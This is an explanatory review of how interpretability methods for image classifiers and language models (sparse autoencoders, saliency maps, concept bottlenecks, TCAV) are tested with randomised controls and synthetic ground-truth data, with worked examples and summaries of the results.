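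Sparse autoencoders have more directions than the activation has numbers, so they rely on using only a few at a time. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical result that an activation has at most one exact description using $m$ or fewer directions if every set of $2m$ directions is linearly independent. Subtracting one such description from a different one would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. For an autoencoder that uses 64 directions at a time, every set of 128 would have to be independent, which is infeasible to check for a large dictionary.

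Even then, only the amounts are unique, and only for a given set of directions. The directions are unique only if the data also contain sufficiently diverse combinations of concepts, as *Position* (2025) explains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proved that an autoencoder can recover the true features if they are so rare that almost every activation contains just one, and if no two of their directions point partly the same way. Photographs of birds don't meet the first condition, since a single picture may contain a crest, a mask, a branch and snow. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that satisfy the known conditions.

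Even a unique direction might not be understandable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that there is no theoretical guarantee that a large set of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions will match human concepts.

### Concepts that are curved

All these results assume that a concept is a direction, so that more of the concept means moving further along a straight line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, object that many concepts form curved sets, or manifolds. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found the days of the week arranged in a loop and colours on a curved surface, with hue running around it. When they moved activations gradually from one day to the next, the model's answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

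A circle of hues shows why the learned directions need not be unique. Place red at $(1,0)$ and the other hues around a circle of radius 1. The four directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ can reconstruct every hue exactly, using non-negative amounts of at most two directions at a time. The same four directions rotated by 45 degrees can do this too. The first set has a direction for red, while in the second set red is an equal mixture of two neighbouring hues. Both sets are valid, so an autoencoder trained twice could find a different one each time.

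Bhalla and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can capture such a shape with a small group of directions that span the space containing it, or tile the shape with directions that respond to different parts. They proved that an idealised autoencoder captures a shape if suitable directions exist, the reconstruction is accurate and the directions are close enough to perpendicular. But all five kinds of autoencoder they trained on the language model fell between capturing and tiling, with many overlapping directions spread over each shape. In the shape for calendar years, some directions became active every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade.

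This weakens the case for naming directions one at a time, since a direction that covers part of the colour circle is hard to interpret without its neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of directions that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, but they call this a workaround. Their evidence comes from a single layer of one language model, so it doesn't show that image classifiers represent crests or bills this way. It is plausible that they represent colour this way, though, and "red" may be a region of a curved surface rather than a direction.

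### From theorems to trained networks

An impossibility theorem shows that a method fails on some model in a class, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

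These results suggest that the theorem matters for more than contrived functions. In the image experiments, though, each question was about changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range, whereas people usually look at regions of a heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often it matters for a region such as a crest.

How often suppressors occur is also uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

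Positive theorems are harder to apply, because a trained network has to meet every condition. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, an autoencoder that keeps exactly $k$ directions active and makes no reconstruction error has features that are unique up to order and scale. Real autoencoders do make errors. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, which is reasonable in practice but well short of the perfect reconstruction the theorem requires. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) is more promising for real data because it derives constraints that hold at the optimum of the training objective without assuming that a few true features generated the activations. These constraints can help explain why an autoencoder learned the directions it did, but they don't show that those directions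 are the concepts a person would name.

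## Tests with random networks and random concepts

The conditions in these theorems are hard to check in a trained network, but random controls are easier to apply. Researchers replace something the explanation is supposed to describe with random numbers, recompute the explanation, and compare it with the original. If a heatmap highlights a cardinal's crest just as brightly for a network with random weights, which can't recognise any bird, the highlighting is no evidence about what the trained network does.

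The same reasoning applies to concepts. If a concept bottleneck model classifies birds just as accurately when its "concepts" are random directions, its accuracy is no evidence that a score named "crest" measures crests. The score might still measure them, but that would need separate evidence.

### Heatmaps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two controls of this kind. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards through the whole network. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages.

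In the second control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled "2", and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the pictures. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one can't depend on the real relationship between pictures and labels.

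They measured similarity with rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. To compare the maps' visual structure, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch, and also compared the directions of the maps' edges.

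| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Signs change, but the map still looks like the object |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues used this combination to bring out the stripes of the tiger cat. Those stripes are weak evidence that the network used stripes, since guided backpropagation would probably have produced them for a random network too.

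For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But in the map for a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages of randomization. This is because the method, like several others, multiplies something like a gradient by the input. Black pixels therefore score zero, so the map for a white digit on a black background shows the digit even if the gradient is random.

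Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to this output. The researchers attributed part of the resemblance to the design of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky but changes at the edge of a wing, so edges stand out even when the weights are random. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted can easily mistake it for the reason behind the classifier's decision.

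### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another test ranked the methods in almost the opposite order to the randomisation test. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each heatmap and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation identified the important regions much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, in all three networks tested. Several of these researchers had helped to develop relevance propagation, which did badly on the randomisation test, but their explanations of why the two tests disagree are sound regardless.

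One explanation is that the test rewards noise. For a patch of two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random picture every time would thus get an excellent score. The gradients of deep networks are themselves very noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

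The other explanation is that a partly random network still shares something with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one channel is ten times as active as another, and both receive random weights from the same normal distribution. When the stronger channel contributes positively, the weaker one has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much.

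Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its logits remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should therefore change little.

Binder and colleagues also drew on earlier replies to Adebayo and colleagues. Sundararajan and Taly had pointed out that integrated gradients pass the test if one keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld had shown that some methods seem to fail because of the task, for instance when the relevant object is the only thing in the picture that any network could respond to. Sundararajan and Taly are correct, but their point doesn't help a viewer whose software displays absolute values.

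These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Guided backpropagation still fails the test, though, because its maps hardly changed even when every layer, including the lower ones, was random. It may have succeeded in the blurring test because it highlights the edges of prominent objects, and blurring those would harm almost any classifier. Binder and colleagues accept the premise that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation, but they recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both pass.

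Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their "smooth" version averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. Their "efficient" version measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole network is randomised, instead of using similarity scores. This should catch a method that produces pure noise, since its maps are as complex before randomisation as after.

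Developers of new methods still use the original procedure. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reasonably takes falling rank correlations as evidence that its heatmaps depend on the model's parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and takes low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because a method that ranked every pixel backwards, from least to most important, would pass exactly as well as the correct one. Reversing both the original map and the randomised one leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged.

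### Random scores in a bottleneck

A bottleneck's accuracy needs a similar control. Tapli and colleagues had already shown that linear bottlenecks can classify well with irrelevant concept names, but they still used CLIP to turn those names into directions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used no names. They filled a table with random numbers from a normal distribution, one row per "concept", and scaled each row to length 1. Multiplying the table by a frozen network's activation gave one meaningless score per row. They trained only the final linear classifier.

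One test used an image network from CLIP on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. As the number of random scores grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts, which came from labelled pictures, a database of common knowledge or a language model, did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random scores. Results were similar on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The random scores worked even though training penalised the final classifier for relying on many scores at once.

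The explanation is that random scores can preserve the information in the activation. Consider the earlier example in which every activation combines $z_1$ units of the direction $(1,1,0)$, "red crest", with $z_2$ units of $(0,0,1)$, "black mask". The weights for "cardinal" were $(4,-1,1)$, so the logit is $3z_1 + z_2$. Now replace the two concepts with two arbitrary directions and give them false names:

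| False name | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | (2, −1, 1) | $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ |
| Long neck | (0, 1, −1) | $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$ |

The final classifier only has to learn the weights 2 and 1, because $2c_1 + c_2 = 3z_1 + z_2$. A bird with 3 units of crest and 2 of mask has the activation $(3,3,2)$ and a cardinal logit of 11. Its false scores are 5 and 1, which also give 11. The bottleneck therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the original network, but its explanation attributes the cardinal prediction mainly to webbed feet.

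Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that this works in general under three assumptions. First, the activations, which have $d$ numbers each, all lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions. If the columns of $U$ span this subspace, every activation can then be written as

$$a = Uz$$

where $z$ has $m$ numbers. Second, the original classifier computes its logits as $Wa$, as most networks do at their last layer. Third, there are $K$ random scores, with $K$ at least as large as $m$, and any function $\sigma$ applied to them is reversible:

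$$c = \sigma(Pa) = \sigma(PUz)$$

Here $P$ is the table of random numbers. Undoing $\sigma$ leaves $PUz$. The columns of $PU$ are linearly independent with probability 1, because random directions practically never line up in a way that loses a dimension. A matrix with this property has a pseudoinverse, written $(PU)^{\dagger}$, which recovers $z$ exactly. The classifier can therefore rebuild the activation and apply the original weights:

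$$\hat a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c) = a, \qquad W\hat a = Wa$$

With a linear bottleneck, where $\sigma$ does nothing, all of these steps collapse into a single table of weights that ordinary training can find.

Srivastava and colleagues had earlier proved that the expected error of random scores vanishes as their number approaches $d$. The new proof shows that $m$ scores may be enough, and $m$ could be far smaller than $d$. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem about random projections of curved surfaces. It shows that the number of scores needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. Rebuilding the activation may then require a more flexible classifier than a weighted sum.

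The proof shows that a classifier can ignore the meaning of its concepts, not that every trained bottleneck does. It requires the function $\sigma$ to be reversible, and a ReLU isn't, so the construction doesn't directly cover the repair that Tapli and colleagues proposed. It also doesn't apply to independent training, where the final part learns from people's concept labels and can't adapt to random scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a fixed rule of this kind on synthetic pictures with known concepts, and it exposed faults that the trained classifiers had hidden.

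The result still weakens the argument that a post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy supports its concept names, because only the small margin above random scores could provide that support.

### Partly random autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are usually judged by how accurately they reconstruct activations and whether people or language models can interpret their directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested both criteria.

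The first test used artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The test measured how well four autoencoder designs recovered the set when each was given the correct number of directions and the correct target for how many to use at once. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

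When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a slightly different design, found only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about two thirds of the variance. TopK uses the same number of directions for every activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Good reconstruction is evidently weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, as the theory of identifiability would predict. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike crests and masks, but TopK was also the best of the four on a benchmark with correlated features.

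Real activations have no known set of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. They made three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
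- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine when each direction becomes active are random, while the thresholds and the directions learn.

The activations came from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. To measure interpretability, the researchers had one copy of a language model describe each direction from the passages that activated it most. Another copy used the description to guess which of 100 new passages would activate the direction. Half of them did. For probing, the researchers picked the single direction that best indicated a known property, such as whether a review was favourable, and measured its accuracy. For causal editing, they altered activations to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checked whether other facts stayed the same.

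The best baselines came close to the fully trained autoencoders on all three measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives the averages over three runs for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
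| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match the trained autoencoders, which is somewhat too strong. Across 30 comparisons in three layers of the two models, full training was significantly better in every one for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so a gap of a few hundredths is a larger share of the possible improvement than it would be if guessing scored 0.

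The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder is free to learn when each direction should be active, and the interpretability test depends on exactly that. The soft-frozen directions can learn a good deal too. Suppose a direction $w_0$ starts at right angles to a true feature $f$. It can then move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

and still satisfy the limit, although its cosine similarity with the feature has risen from 0 to 0.6. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, a random direction would almost never come that close by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly. That is true, but a direction doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful for finding or editing it.

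The frozen encoder is a more convincing control for interpretability, because random weights determine what activates each direction. About 30% of its directions still scored above 0.7. This suggests that among tens of thousands of random patterns, some will fit a simple description by chance, so a few well-chosen examples are weak evidence. An average over randomly chosen directions is better evidence, especially when compared with the same average for a baseline.

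There is much less evidence for image networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at the pictures that activated them. Some trained directions in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. They call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. This would be particularly useful for autoencoders trained on image classifiers.

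### How stable a concept direction is

Kim and colleagues included a random control in TCAV from the start by repeating the procedure with many batches of random pictures. This is necessary because the concept direction depends on the random pictures as well as the concept pictures. In the earlier example, the red-crest pictures had activations around $(5,4)$ and the random pictures around $(1,1)$. The table shows results for the same network and five cardinals when the random pictures have a different average activation. The third column gives the sensitivity $S$ for the four cardinals whose first number is above 3.

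| Average of random pictures | Concept direction | $S$ | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.80, 0.60) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| (2, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (4, 1) | (0.32, 0.95) | −0.3 | 0 |

The second batch more than halves the sensitivity but leaves the TCAV score unchanged, because the score depends only on the sensitivity's sign. The third batch turns crests from evidence for "cardinal" into evidence against it. Its pictures and the crest pictures have similar first numbers, so the direction mostly reflects the second number.

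Larger batches reduce accidental variation. The average of $N$ random pictures typically differs from the average of the whole collection by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of pictures halves the error. But using larger batches, or more of them, cannot correct for the choice of collection. Random pictures drawn from all of ImageNet will give a different direction from those drawn only from photographs of birds, though each direction may be stable from batch to batch.

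A concept's learned direction also depends on the pictures used to show the concept. In the synthetic test by Schmalwasser and colleagues, directions learned from abstract patterns had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with directions learned for the same concepts from the kind of picture the network had to classify. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since their directions can depend heavily on the random values training starts from.

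A concept that passes Kim and colleagues' test has a direction that affects the logit more consistently than chance would explain, but that direction may not represent the concept it is named after. If every picture of a red crest was taken in the snow, the direction may represent snow instead. Repeating the test with more random batches wouldn't reveal this, because the concept pictures stay the same.

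## Tests in which the right explanation is known

A direction learned from pictures of red crests in snow could represent the crest, the snow or both. Researchers can settle such questions by building the data themselves, so that they know the right explanation before they compute one. They might paste a small tag onto every picture of a cardinal in the training set, confirm that the network relies on the tag, and then check whether the explanation includes it. They can also generate pictures with chosen concepts, such as a cardinal with a yellow crest, and mark each concept score right or wrong.

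Planted cues are common in this research. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists many datasets to which researchers have added obvious ones, including patches of colour, watermarks and QR codes. But a network may ignore a planted cue, so these tests also need evidence that the network uses it.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset whose captions varied in reliability. With no noise, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead, such as "rabbit".

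A network trained on reliable captions could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions, and took its accuracy as a measure of how much it relied on the object. By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs. For cucumbers, networks trained on less reliable captions were more accurate on this test, so they relied more on the object.

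The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Kim and colleagues used pictures of the class for the object concept and captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels for the caption concept. The object concept scored high for cabs at every noise level, and its score for cucumbers rose as the noise increased.

Fifty people recruited online also looked at heatmaps for two of the four networks (0% and 100% noise), made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture. Each person did six tasks about one network. In each task, they saw four pictures with their heatmaps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

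This result is surprising because the question suited heatmaps. The object and the caption were in different places, so a viewer only had to see which region the network used, not what it detected there. The heatmaps may have failed because lettering has sharp edges, which several heatmap methods highlight even in untrained networks.

The experiment is about nine years old, and it was small. Fifty people did six tasks each, which gives 300 judgements and a margin of error of about six percentage points even if all the judgements were independent. The tasks covered only two networks and three classes. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people were almost always right when given TCAV scores, but nobody in the study saw TCAV scores. The original paper compares people's readings of heatmaps with the researchers' own reading of a chart.

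The ground truth was approximate too, because a network that can classify an image from either the object or the caption would stay accurate without captions, even if captions strongly affected it when present. Pictures of cabs captioned "cucumber" would have been a better test. This problem disappears with 100% noise, since random captions are useless for classification. But people who saw the 100%-noise network's heatmaps for cabs still rated the object and the caption about equally important.

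### Cues the user does not suspect

Kim and colleagues' participants knew they had to choose between the object and the caption, but people who audit a network usually have no list of possible cues to choose from. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a cue that the user had no reason to look for.

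They used X-rays of hands, labelled by the age category of the bones, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each dataset they added a cue to one class $j$ in the training pictures. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they took pictures that it did not assign to class $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

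$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as spurious if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This is stronger evidence than the caption test, because it shows that adding the cue changes the answer.

They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the cue.

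| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged X-rays, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious network on blurred X-rays, with the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal network on tagged X-rays, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on clean X-rays, with each other | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

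The heatmaps located the tag fairly well when the network used it, but they also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. None of the methods located the blur.

The last row represents a user who has only clean X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert such a user. This is clear for guided backpropagation, because the two networks' maps look much alike. The other maps differ more, but gradients are noisy, and a user who has only the faulty network can't compare its maps with a sound network's.

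TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, though not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But when they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the scores of the spurious and normal networks. This is what one would expect from the way TCAV works. Suppose a network's logit is

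$$z = 2w + 5t$$

where $w$ measures some feature of the wrist and $t$ is 1 if the tag is present. The sensitivity to $w$ is 2 whether or not the second term exists, so a user who tests only the wrist can't discover the tag.

Concept discovery should help here because it doesn't need a list of suspected cues. However, when Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation step on the altered pictures, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and did not work for the stripes or the blur. ACE builds its concepts from segments, so it can't find a cue that segmentation misses. Methods that factorise activations don't have this dependence on segmentation.

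Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them had been warned about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
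|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale, although heatmaps and TCAV lowered it from 4 to 3 for the spurious network and left it at 4 for the normal one. That difference might make a careful user investigate further, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

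*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied with a different measure, designed to be comparable across all types of explanation, and concluded that some post-hoc methods may reveal unknown cues after all. The two papers agree that the choice of method and cue matters a great deal. It still seems sound to check for a visible cue as Adebayo and colleagues advise, by testing it explicitly on pictures that contain it and for the class it predicts.

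### A correct rule in place of a trained one

A planted cue tests whether an explanation finds what the network uses. For bottlenecks, another question is whether a score measures the concept it is named for. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They knew every picture's true concepts and the rule that maps those concepts to one of 36 classes.

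Several post-hoc bottlenecks, all built on a frozen network, learned their concept scores from different sources. Some learned from separate sets of concept pictures. Others learned from the task's own pictures, labelled by CLIP, the image model DINOv3, or Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase. Each bottleneck then classified pictures both with an ordinary trained classifier and with the correct rule.

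| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, a quarter of them wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect even when the concept scores were bad, because training can fit it to bad scores, just as it can to random ones. The correct rule is fixed, so its accuracy fell to 21% with concepts learned from abstract patterns and to 4% with Grounding DINO's labels, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

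The abstract patterns are the more worrying case, because users of TCAV and Post-hoc CBM often take their concept pictures from a separate dataset. This concept predictor was 98% accurate on pictures like those it was trained on, so checking it there would not have revealed the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found a related problem with concept directions in general, which often classify concept pictures accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

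Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether concept scores will transfer to a task without concept labels for that task. A user trains a simple classifier to tell the concept pictures' activations from those of the task pictures. If it can do so easily, the scores will probably transfer badly. Across the four sets of concept pictures tested, how easily the classifier separated the two had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

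Grounding DINO's concept accuracy of 85% needs more caution, because each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so a model can get most concepts right by answering "absent". Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it struggled to detect the concepts, which they attributed to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and the test's geometric shapes on a white background. It would probably do better on photographs of birds. The correct rule is also a strict test, since it can fail just because the scores are on the wrong scale.

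### Why systematic errors do more harm

The bottleneck trained on true labels did well even though a quarter of those labels were wrong. The effect of label errors depends on whether they correlate with something else in the picture. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where $a_1$ is 1 if the bird has a crest and $a_2$ is 1 if there is snow, and all four combinations are equally common. One labelling model outputs "crest" whenever it detects a crest or snow. Another mislabels a random quarter of the pictures. Both have a 25% error rate.

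| Picture | True label | Label from the snow-biased model | Average label with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crest, no snow | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No crest, snow | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Crest, no snow | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Crest, snow | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The best linear fit to the snow-biased labels is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 a_1 + \tfrac12 a_2$, so the "crest" score depends as much on snow as on crests. The best linear fit to the randomly wrong labels is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 a_1$. The random errors halve the weight on the crest but add no weight on snow, so every crested bird still scores higher than every bird without a crest.

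Schmalwasser and colleagues derived the general condition. If $\tilde c$ is the label a model supplies and $c$ the true one, the errors leave the learned concept unchanged when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a_j\big] = 0$$

for every number $a_j$ in the activation. In the example, the snow-biased labels give $\tfrac14$ for snow, while the random errors give zero. More pictures make the random errors average out more completely, but they only make the fit to the systematic ones more precise.

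In the Elements experiment, Grounding DINO's errors correlated with particular activations, and random errors did not. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling models by this correlation. That would rank Grounding DINO best of the three, although it did worst with the correct rule, so the correlation is a poor guide unless one also considers how large the errors are.

### Birds with one attribute changed

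Elements lacks the complexity of photographs. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test with 38,400 generated pictures of CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown or a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. A bottleneck that infers attributes from the species should still report the blue jay's usual blue crown.

Image generators tend to draw the ordinary blue jay regardless of the prompt. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that would naturally have a yellow crown. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they averaged the two pictures' noise estimates where these were similar, and they loosened this link as the pictures took shape. They generated 500 pictures for each combination, kept the 50 that a second model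 rated most clearly correct, and had people check samples of the results.

They then tested bottlenecks trained on the real photographs. The table shows how often each bottleneck predicted the new attribute, which was visible, and the old one, which was gone. The last column gives each bottleneck's accuracy for the same attributes on real photographs.

| | Reported the new attribute | Reported the old attribute | Accuracy on CUB |
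|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every bottleneck detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected by chance. That baseline is a little unfair, because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a conservative model will usually predict that an attribute is absent. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Both standard bottlenecks reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. The concept embedding model did the opposite, so it must respond to the attribute to some extent, though it still missed more than half of the changes.

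This supports the suspicion raised by the CUB audit that bottlenecks recognise the species and then fill in its usual attributes. Species-wide training labels can't be the only reason, because bottlenecks trained on labels for individual photographs detected the new attribute only 27–33% of the time. The artificial look of the pictures probably doesn't explain everything either, because Bader and colleagues used only species for which a bird classifier had correctly identified all 20 ordinary generated pictures.

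CLIP and similar models did better, but still not well. Each had to pick one attribute from a group, such as all the crown colours, and random guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. The best model picked the new attribute in 46.8% of cases, and most models picked the old one two to three times as often as chance would predict. Label-free bottlenecks get their concept labels from models like these, so their labels are likely to contain the systematic errors that do the most harm.

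### Do autoencoder directions respond?

Each SUB image shows a new bird with an unusual attribute, but SUB has no before-and-after pairs of the same bird. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made such pairs, called synCUB, to test sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, for example its breast from solid to spotted, while keeping its pose and background. For a second set, synCOCO, they removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from everyday scenes.

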